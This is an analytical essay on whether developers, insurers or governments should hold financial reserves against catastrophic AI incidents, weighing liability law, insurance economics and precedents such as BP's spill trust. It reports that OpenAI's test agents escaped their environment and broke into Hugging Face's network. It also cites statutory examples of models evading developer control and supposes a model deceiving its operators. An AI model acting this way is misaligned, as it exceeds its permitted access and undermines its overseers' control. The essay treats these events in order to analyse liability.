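# Who should hold financial reserves against catastrophic AI incidents: developers, insurers or governments

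## What a catastrophic AI incident could cost, and who would pay today

Financial reserves against catastrophic AI incidents are money, or binding claims on money, set aside to pay victims if an AI system causes a disaster. Insurers, investors, governments or the companies that develop the most capable systems could hold these reserves, or they could share the task. A bad enough accident would cost more than the responsible company owns, and insurers currently sell little cover for such accidents.

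Suppose an AI system caused several billion dollars of damage or killed a few hundred people. As of October 2026, there is little sign that anyone has set money aside for such a loss, beyond a few hundred million dollars of insurance and whatever the developer has in the bank.

### The terms

A catastrophic AI incident is an event, caused or materially enabled by an AI system, that kills or injures dozens of people or more, or costs at least about $1 billion.

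A reserve is cash set aside, or a claim that somebody else has to honor, such as an insurance policy. It differs from an accrual, which is the expected cost a company records as a liability when it expects to lose a lawsuit. An accrual lowers reported profit but sets no cash aside, so the company may have spent the money on computer chips by the time a judgment arrives.

Ex ante funding means collecting the money before any loss occurs, as an insurer does with premiums. Ex post funding means raising it afterwards, by borrowing, taxes or a charge on the industry. Several payers can also split a loss by size. Suppose a developer agrees to pay the first $10 million of any loss, one insurer agrees to pay the part between $10 million and $100 million, and a second insurer the part between $100 million and $300 million. The developer's $10 million is called its retention, and each insurer's part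 is called a layer. If the loss is $150 million, the developer pays $10 million, the first insurer $90 million and the second $50 million. If the loss is $2 billion, nobody has agreed in advance to pay the remaining $1.7 billion.

Having the money ready can also make accidents more likely, because people tend to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. This is called moral hazard. A company without insurance can also take too little care if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. If it owns $5 billion and could cause $50 billion of damage, it can lose only the $5 billion, so the other $45 billion gives it no further financial reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

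Correlated losses arise together from one cause, which makes an insurer's yearly claims harder to predict. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects about ten claims and will seldom see more than twenty if the claims are independent. If all 1,000 policyholders run the same AI model and every claim comes from a fault in that model, the average can still be ten a year, but that may mean 99 years without claims and one year with 1,000. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes his remark.

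Whether the developer owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The difference matters more for AI than for most products because the evidence of carelessness is inside the developer's systems. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque models and long supply chains put claimants at a lasting disadvantage under both rules, because causation is hard to prove when a model's maker, the company that adapted it and the company that used it all contributed to the harm.

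### Where the law puts the threshold

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, has the definition that newer texts follow. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the act, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also be doing one of the following:

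- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. It also excludes lost equity value, so even a collapse in share prices would not count toward the billion dollars.

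California's definition is too narrow for compensating victims. If a faulty model gave thousands of clinics slightly wrong drug doses, several hundred patients could die without the event meeting the definition. Nobody would be building a weapon, and the model would not be doing anything like committing a crime or have escaped anyone's control.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and list of dangerous behaviors as California's law. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

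The same numbers appear in a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating among lawmakers when Politico reported on it on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, a shorter list than California's. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports the criticism that these thresholds are high and that a company subject to the bill wrote it.

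The two states use the threshold to define the risks that developers have to assess and report on, and Anthropic's draft uses it to set the point at which a judge could halt a model. None of them makes any money available when the threshold is crossed.

### Three test losses

Any answer to who should hold the reserves has to work for losses of different sizes. Losses of $2 billion, $50 billion and $1 trillion make a useful test. The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts, of what might make up each sum.

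A $2 billion incident could happen if a developer's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and destroyed data at 400 companies before anyone stopped them, with an average loss of $5 million per company. A single developer would be responsible, the victims could be identified, and most of them would know within weeks what they had lost.

A $50 billion incident could begin with an update to a popular model that introduces an error into billing, scheduling and ordering at 10,000 businesses, and takes a month to trace. The average loss is again $5 million. These losses are entirely correlated, because the same error causes all of them. CSIS points to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example of the same pattern in conventional software. In that outage, one faulty update to a security program disabled computers at companies all over the world.

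An AI incident could cost $1 trillion if a small group used a model's help to make and release a pathogen that killed 100,000 people in a dozen countries. At $5 million per death, the deaths would account for half of the total, and medical care and closed businesses for the rest.

The cases differ in more than cost. Tran uses Louis W. Pauly's way of sorting risks by their complexity and by how long an effective response takes. Private insurance works best when the victims, their locations and their losses are easy to identify. In sudden, complicated crises that cross borders, governments tend to act alone and improvise. The $2 billion case is close to what insurers already understand. The $1 trillion case would look more like a financial crash or a war, and claimants in different countries would get different answers about which court should hear their claims and whose law applies.

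No reserve could compensate for an AI disaster that killed everyone, because no one would be left to claim, award or pay the money. Reserves could reduce that risk only indirectly, if the duty to hold them made developers more careful.

### Who would pay now

After the $2 billion loss, the victims would turn to the developer. Most have no contract with it that would limit their claims, but in an American court they would generally have to prove negligence, and they would receive nothing until they won or settled. If they won, the developer's insurers would pay up to their limits. OpenAI's reported limit for emerging AI risks is $300 million (CSIS, citing the Financial Times), which is 15% of this loss. The company would have to pay the other $1.7 billion from its own funds. A large developer can find money on that scale. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which CSIS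 says it is paying from its balance sheet. A start-up whose agents did the same damage would go bankrupt, and the 400 companies would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

In the $50 billion case, the developer's contracts matter more than its insurance. Deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, have usually accepted the supplier's standard terms. OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other suppliers offer comparable terms. If each of the 10,000 businesses pays $100,000 a year, the developer owes them at most $1 billion in total, or 2% of their losses. The large suppliers make an exception for intellectual property and promise to cover customers against copyright and similar claims. That promise does not extend to bodily injury, wrongful death,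 fraud, cyberattacks or regulatory penalties, which are what a catastrophe would consist of.

So $49 billion stays with the deployers, whose own insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS says big companies routinely accept these terms from AI suppliers, though they would accept them from nobody else, because there are only a handful of suppliers and the alternative is to do without AI. It adds that a developer that cannot estimate its own exposure can hardly take on its customers' exposure as well, which explains the terms but doesn't make deployers better able to pay.

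Patients, shoppers and others at the end of the chain never signed the developer's terms, so the cap does not bind them. They can sue the deployer, which may have no money, or the developer, but a claim against the developer faces the problems of proof that Tran describes. CSIS expects much of the loss to fall on these people and on small deployers, neither of whom can afford it.

Private payers could cover very little of a $1 trillion loss. The developer would argue that the people who released the pathogen, not its model, caused the deaths, and New York's act expressly preserves a developer's freedom to blame another person or factor. Even a developer that lost every case would run out of money long before it had paid all the claims. Victims would then have to rely on their own savings and insurance, and on whatever governments decided to give. In the middle of an emergency, governments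 would have to decide how much to pay, who was eligible and where the money would come from. Tran raises the further difficulty of justifying public spending on the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The nearest thing to a real test so far was a small incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one it had not yet released, were running in a test environment with reduced safety restrictions. One of the agents obtained an access key and moved deeper into Hugging Face's network. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the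 intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

This should have been an easy compensation case, because the victim knew who had done it and OpenAI acknowledged that its models were involved. There was also evidence of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's technical report, which showed that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Some security researchers also blamed a misconfigured test environment. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the event the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. That may be the better description for researchers, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to focus on the misconfiguration,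 because a negligence claim requires a human failure.

On July 28, Delangue publicly asked OpenAI for complete records of what its models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build better defenses. He did not sue. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that he told CNN his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. He described "good talks" with OpenAI but gave no amount.

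No payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face has become public, and when Jacobs wrote, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The computing power would have gone to the wider research community, so it would not have been compensation in the ordinary sense. It would also have cost OpenAI less than $100 million if that figure referred to list prices. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI* (2026) puts the company's margin on computing at 70%. The same article estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips used, on computing for its own investigation, in which AI models searched more than 7 billion log entries. The cost of the break-in to Hugging Face is harder to estimate.

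Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported on September 29 that a public-interest law group, not Hugging Face, had sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, the plaintiff wants a court order to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI says the suit is without merit. Such an order would not compensate Hugging Face, but a ruling on who is legally responsible for an agent's conduct would help later claimants considerably.

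One case is limited evidence. Hugging Face has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI that a bereaved family would not have, and the two companies may have settled privately. Still, Hugging Face knew who had wronged it, had strong evidence, and decided it could not afford a lawsuit. Most of the 400 victims in the $2 billion case would be in a worse position to sue.

### What the law obliges developers to hold

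Massachusetts began requiring drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and CSIS notes that every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. An oil tanker cannot dock at most major terminals without cover for spills and collisions. The two state laws on catastrophic AI risk require large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, assess their risks and report incidents. Neither law requires them to set money aside or carry insurance.

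The penalties are also small and depend little on the harm caused. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can bring these actions, and New York's act expressly creates no right for private persons to sue over violations. Victims keep whatever claims they had under ordinary law. New York collects money from large developers in advance, in proportionate shares, but spends it on the office that administers the act.

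Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, and the Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. In September, CNA carried a Reuters report on Senate talks over a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would block some state laws. If victims were allowed to rely on this duty, which was not settled, it could help their claims by giving courts a standard for judging developers. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Anthropic's draft would require testing and independent evaluation and would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. As the press has described them, these proposals aim to prevent a disaster but do not address paying for one.

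On October 7, a House Democrat floated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would raise what a developer owes but would not by themselves ensure that it can pay. Mondaq, a legal news service, carried an assessment that the competing bills were unlikely to advance soon and that liability for frontier AI remained unresolved, with some in government and industry opposing any liability shield because they believe exposure to lawsuits is what makes developers careful.

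The European Union has moved further toward strict liability but does not require companies to hold funds. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault, and in difficult technical cases a court may presume part of this. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in claims that do depend on fault. Only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. An unreleased model in an internal test has also arguably not reached the market, so the directive may not apply to it.

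## The case for developers holding the money

A developer decides how to train a model, what tests to run and when to release it. It knows more about the model's faults than any regulator or insurer, and it collects the revenue. People who want developers to hold the reserves argue that a company with this much control should face the full cost of its mistakes, because otherwise it gains from releasing a model early while other people bear the risk.

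*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) stresses the developer's knowledge of its own models. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's safety claims, because the company either tests the model itself or relies on outside evaluators. The paper argues that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their models, just as a nuclear operator that fails to secure its plant remains liable for the harm third parties then cause. Under that rule, a developer with weak safeguards could not escape liability in the $1 trillion pathogen case by blaming the people who released the pathogen.

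This view has support in the Trump administration, which has otherwise resisted new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026 that Congress should not give AI developers "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules.

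Bessent's claim that the developers were asking for an exemption is partly true, since OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI. But in an essay that month, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. He was probably asking for relief from competition law, which would leave victims free to sue.

Existing law may also be weaker than Bessent and Sacks assume. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. Even if courts settled both questions in favor of the victims, the developer would still need enough money to pay them.

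### Why limited assets lead to too little care

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The accident causes a loss of L. Society wants to minimize the cost of care plus the expected loss:

x + p(x) × L

The firm cannot lose more than its assets, A. If it must pay for any harm it causes, it minimizes:

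x + p(x) × min(A, L)

The two formulas are the same when A is at least as large as L. When A is smaller, the firm treats a loss of L as a loss of only A.

Suppose that spending $100 million a year on precautions would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected annual loss would fall from $500 million to $250 million, so the precautions would be worth buying. But a firm with only $10 billion at stake would see its own expected loss fall from $100 million to $50 million. It would save less than it spent, so it would not buy them. The firm would need at least $20 billion at stake to break even.

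A firm that can adjust its spending gradually will spend more on care until one more dollar reduces its own expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens where −p′(x) × A = 1. Since L is five times A in this example, the firm stops when another dollar would still prevent about $5 of expected harm to society.

The calculation above assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing, so spending $100 million would remove its whole expected liability, which is 1% of A. The care pays for itself once the firm has $10 billion at stake, instead of $20 billion. But the careful firm still has a 0.5% chance of an accident each year, and the victims would receive nothing from the firm. The negligence result also depends on courts being able to tell whether the developer took care.

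For a large listed company, A includes more than cash, because shareholders also lose if a disaster destroys the value of the business. But they can't lose more than they invested. An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls this limited liability a privilege that the state grants on the understanding that firms insure against the harm they do or otherwise compensate for it. It proposes a federal license for AI developers that would require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". It would also make executives personally liable in some cases and bar them from insuring against that liability. An executive with $50 million would add almost nothing to what victims could collect after a $50 billion loss, but the risk of losing the entire $50 million might well change the executive's decision about a release.

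### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to deter accidents too large for any developer to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss, normally as punishment for malicious or reckless behavior. Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness and base them on the uninsurable risk the developer took, meaning the risk of a harm so large that nobody could enforce or insure an award for it.

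Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million a year. It also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, such as deceiving its operators to finish a task and injuring a few people. If a court awards $1 billion after the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment is also $10 million a year. This gives the developer a financial reason to take the larger risk seriously, and a large developer can pay $1 billion.

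The break-in at Hugging Face would be the sort of event Weil has in mind if a court agreed that agents escaping a test could have done far more damage, but it is difficult to estimate how much more. The right award would be $10 billion if the true chance of the $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 10,000, and $100 million if it were 1 in a million. No jury could confidently choose between these numbers. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the actual loss. An accident that did $10 million of harm would then support punitive damages of about $90 million, unless courts counted the harm that could have happened.

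The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would make developers keep more money available, partly because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay such damages. But the damages would not build up a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe, because the money would go to whoever sued over the near miss.

### What Anthropic has, and what it has promised to spend

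The best public evidence on a developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before offering its shares to the public. According to thezvi, a Substack newsletter that quotes the filing, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. The company filed an amendment on November 2 with figures for September 30. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), cash had fallen to $95.6 billion and short-term investments had risen to $36.3 billion, for a total of $131.9 billion. The company's debt was $6.2 billion.

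Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the share sale in November brought Anthropic about $79.4 billion more. Adding this to the September total gives about $211 billion, before any spending since then. Anthropic could pay the $50 billion test loss from this money, at least for now.

Most of this money already has a purpose. Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments differ widely because the company left the total blank in its October filing. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft, with a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which included both potential spending and firm commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026)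 cites Fortune's estimate of $542 billion to $567 billion.

Anthropic's own total in the November 2 amendment was $895.4 billion. It excluded $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total had risen to $900.9 billion by November 10, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 30. That $70.7 billion is a third of the $211 billion.

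Anthropic also told investors that its insurance may not be enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophic incident. According to the National Law Review, the company added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price or at all, which would leave it with large uninsured losses. Lawyers have reason to word such warnings broadly, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. Even so, Anthropic expects to bear much of a catastrophic loss itself, and the published accounts of its filing mention no fund set aside for one.

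OpenAI's finances are harder to see. It has filed confidentially for a share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the offering will not come in 2026. The main evidence about its reserves is a 2025 Financial Times report, which Dey summarized for Reuters. According to the report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI's outside cover for emerging AI risks was well below the $300 million that others reported. Reuters could not verify the report, and the lawsuits discussed in the report were mostly about copyright. No public filing shows whether OpenAI set up the captive.

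### The forms a reserve can take

If a developer with $10 billion puts $4 billion in a trust, it can't spend that $4 billion on chips before the victims win their case. The transfer alone doesn't give the developer more to lose, because it still has $10 billion at stake. But a legal requirement to hold reserves can raise A by making firms with too few assets find more before they start.

How much protection victims get depends on who controls the money and what happens to it in a bankruptcy.

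| Form | Who can use the money before an accident | What victims can collect if the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| General balance sheet | The developer, for anything | A share of what remains after secured lenders, alongside suppliers and other creditors |
| Accrual | The developer, for anything, because no cash has moved | The same share as with a general balance sheet |
| Captive | The captive's managers, within limits set by its insurance regulator | Up to the policy limit, if the captive has the cash and the policy pays victims directly |
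| Trust or escrow | Only the trustee or escrow agent, on agreed terms | The money in the account, which other creditors ordinarily cannot reach |
| Surety bond | Nobody; the surety company promises to pay from its own funds | Up to the amount of the bond, if the surety company is solvent |
| Minimum asset rule | The developer, as long as it stays above the minimum | The same share as with a general balance sheet |

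Victims who rely on the general balance sheet compete with the developer's suppliers for its money. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Suppose a disaster bankrupted the company when it had $132 billion left, the victims were owed $50 billion, and the three suppliers claimed the full $276 billion. If nobody else had a claim, each creditor would get about 40 cents on the dollar, which would give the victims about $20 billion. They would get more if the suppliers could resell the capacity, because that would reduce the suppliers' claims.

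An accrual gives them no more protection, and a developer cannot make one for a disaster that has not happened. US accounting rules allow an accrual only when the company has probably already incurred a loss and can reasonably estimate its size. Anthropic could record an accrual for a copyright suit it was about to settle, but not for the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe in 2028.

Some captives' policies pay victims directly, but others reimburse the developer after it has paid them, which is little use to victims if the developer has no money. Captives also often lend money back to their owners. If OpenAI set up a captive with $5 billion and borrowed $4 billion of it to buy chips, the captive would have $1 billion in cash and OpenAI's promise to repay the rest.

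A trust avoids this as long as its terms forbid such loans. The terms also need to specify when the trustee can release the money. If the trustee can pay only after a final court judgment, the money will be safe but victims may wait years for it.

A surety company takes on the risk that the developer will not pay. If it has to pay victims, it tries to recover the money from the developer, so it usually asks for collateral, especially from a young company. Texas requires bonds or similar security from oil drillers to make sure wells get plugged, but the cost of plugging a well is far easier to predict than the cost of an AI disaster.

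### BP's trust and the coal companies' promises

BP is the best example of a company paying for a disaster itself. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an 87-day oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. US law limited BP's liability for economic damages to $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. Under heavy pressure from the White House, BP agreed in June to waive the limit and put $20 billion into a trust for claims.

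BP could spread its payments into the $20 billion Deepwater Horizon trust over several years. It agreed to pay $5 billion in 2010 and $1.25 billion in each quarter after that, and it suspended its dividend for the rest of 2010. It also pledged income from its oil and gas production in the Gulf as security for the remaining payments. If BP had gone bankrupt, the victims would have had the money already in the trust and a claim on that income. The claims office had paid about $6 billion to more than 200,000 people and businesses by early 2012, and BP finished funding the trust later that year.

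BP's payments for the Deepwater Horizon spill are strong evidence that a large company can pay for a very large accident, but BP set up its compensation trust only after the explosion. BP had a captive insurer, Jupiter Insurance, but press reports put the insurer's limit for such an event at $700 million, about 1% of the roughly $65 billion the spill eventually cost BP. Most of the money came from profits and asset sales. The same accident would have bankrupted a small driller.

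An AI developer might also find it harder than BP did to pay in instalments. BP's other oil fields kept producing while it paid. If a faulty model caused a $50 billion loss, a court or regulator might order the developer to withdraw it, and that model could be the source of most of the developer's revenue. A pledge of future income would then be worth little when victims needed it. A trust funded before the accident would not depend on that income.

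American coal companies show what can happen when the law accepts a company's own promise instead of a surety bond or collateral. Since 1977, federal law has required mining companies to guarantee that they will restore the land after mining. Most buy a bond or put up collateral, but a state may let a financially strong company rely on its own promise, which is known as self-bonding. One way to qualify was to have a net worth of at least $10 million, liabilities no more than 2.5 times net worth, and current assets at least 1.2 times current liabilities.

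Then coal prices fell, and Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion of self-bonds. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and accepted a priority claim for $61 million in the bankruptcy. For Arch, the state accepted $75 million against about $486 million, so in both cases it accepted about 15% of the self-bonded amount.

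Wyoming did not have to pay the difference, because the companies replaced their self-bonds with other guarantees as they reorganized, which they could do only because they survived. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

The coal companies passed the financial tests while their industry was doing well, and the tests gave too little warning before falling prices hurt them all at once. A minimum asset rule for AI developers could fail in the same way if investors lost confidence in the whole industry. Such a rule could also miss most of a developer's obligations. US accounting rules generally keep a purchase commitment off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, so a test that compared liabilities with net worth would count little of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments.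 If developers are to hold the money, it needs to be in a trust or a similar account that they can't spend from.

### Objections

A reserve large enough for a catastrophe is expensive. Its cost is the difference between what the developer pays to raise the money and what the trust earns on it. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%. If the trust held government bonds that paid 4%, a $50 billion reserve would cost 4.5% a year, or $2.25 billion. If the chance of a $50 billion loss is 1% a year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, so the reserve costs more than four times the average loss it covers. The cost might be lower, since lenders should charge less to a company that can survive an accident.

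This is a good argument against making every developer hold the full amount. If ten developers each kept $50 billion, they would tie up $500 billion for accidents that would rarely happen to all of them in the same year. The argument is weaker against a smaller reserve. On the same assumptions, $5 billion in trust would cost $225 million a year and cover all of the $2 billion test loss.

A high minimum would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. Bessent warned in the same testimony that innovation would stop if the big labs were allowed to capture their regulators. Shavell recognized a version of this problem in later work on minimum asset rules. Suppose a start-up's model would bring society $400 million of benefits a year and cause $250 million of expected harm. Society would be better off with the model, but a rule requiring $50 billion in assets would keep the start-up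 out.

A start-up that owns $100 million and can cause $50 billion of damage is the clearest case of a judgment-proof firm. Exempting it because it is small would leave out the company with the weakest reason to be careful. A fairer rule would base the reserve on what a model can do. A start-up with a harmless scheduling tool would owe nothing, while one with a model that could help make a pathogen would need a richer backer. The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws does not make this distinction.

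An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. After that, the developer cannot see who uses the model or withdraw it, and it may earn nothing from most users. The argument that developers should hold the money because of their control, knowledge and profit is therefore weaker for open-weight developers. A university lab that published a model might face claims over a modified version years later, when it no longer had the money to pay them.

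But the developer still decides whether to release the model, and liability should influence that decision most because nobody can reverse it. A reserve for an open-weight model would have to be in place before release and last for many years. A rule this strict would stop many releases, including useful ones. Bessent told the committee that he wanted both more American open-source models and full liability for the companies that build them, but he has not said how he would reconcile the two. American courts would also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

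A safe harbor frees a developer from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, for example, would have protected developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers if they published certain technical documents. Supporters say this gives companies a clear target and rewards openness. Kierans and colleagues say the liability cap for American nuclear plants can similarly encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily.

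A developer might do only what the standard requires. Suppose the firm with $10 billion at stake can meet the standard for $20 million a year, which cuts the chance of a $50 billion loss from 1% to 0.9%. Meeting it removes the firm's expected liability of $100 million, so the firm pays. Spending another $80 million would bring the chance down to 0.5% and save society a further $200 million, but the firm would gain nothing. A standard for AI could also be out of date within months.

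A safe harbor would also remove a developer's reason to hold a reserve, because the developer would owe no damages. Congress could avoid this by capping liability only for developers that had already put the full amount of the cap in a trust. With a cap of $20 billion, victims of a $50 billion accident could count on $20 billion but would need another source for the remaining $30 billion.

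## The case for insurers and investors carrying the risk

Ten developers that each put $50 billion in trust would tie up $500 billion, but an insurer could cover all ten with much less. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a $50 billion loss, and one accident does not make another more likely. The chance of two or more accidents in the same year is then about 0.4%, so an insurer with $50 billion could pay every claim in all but about one year in 230. European rules similarly require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

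The saving disappears if the accidents are not independent. If all ten developers relied on the same faulty safety technique, or a criminal group found a way to misuse all ten models, the insurer could owe several times what it had.

Victims are also better protected if an insurer has promised to pay. The law requires insurers to hold capital against their promises, and a regulator checks that they do. If a developer goes bankrupt, the companies that sold it computing power have no claim on the insurer's assets, so the insurer can still pay victims up to the policy limit.

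### Prices and inspections

An insurer can also give a developer a reason to be careful. The firm in the earlier example had $10 billion at stake and would not spend $100 million a year on precautions that halved a 1% chance of a $50 billion loss. Suppose the law made it insure the full $50 billion, at a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium would be $500 million a year without the precautions and $250 million with them, so the firm would spend the $100 million to save $250 million.

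The insurer can offer this discount only if it can see whether the developer has taken the precautions. Otherwise it must charge the same price either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. This is why insurers want inspections and tests. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, says insurers often decide whether to cover a model by simulating how frequently it makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit.

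Insurers have made other technologies safer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, points out that insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products and later set up the institute that rates how well American cars protect people in crashes. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

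After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was killing patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as a major reason for the fall, though probably not the only one.

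Those insurers had thousands of claims to learn from, but an insurer of five frontier developers would have very few, and perhaps none from a catastrophe. It would have to rely on engineers who understood the models, as nuclear insurers rely on engineers who understand reactors.

### Making developers buy insurance

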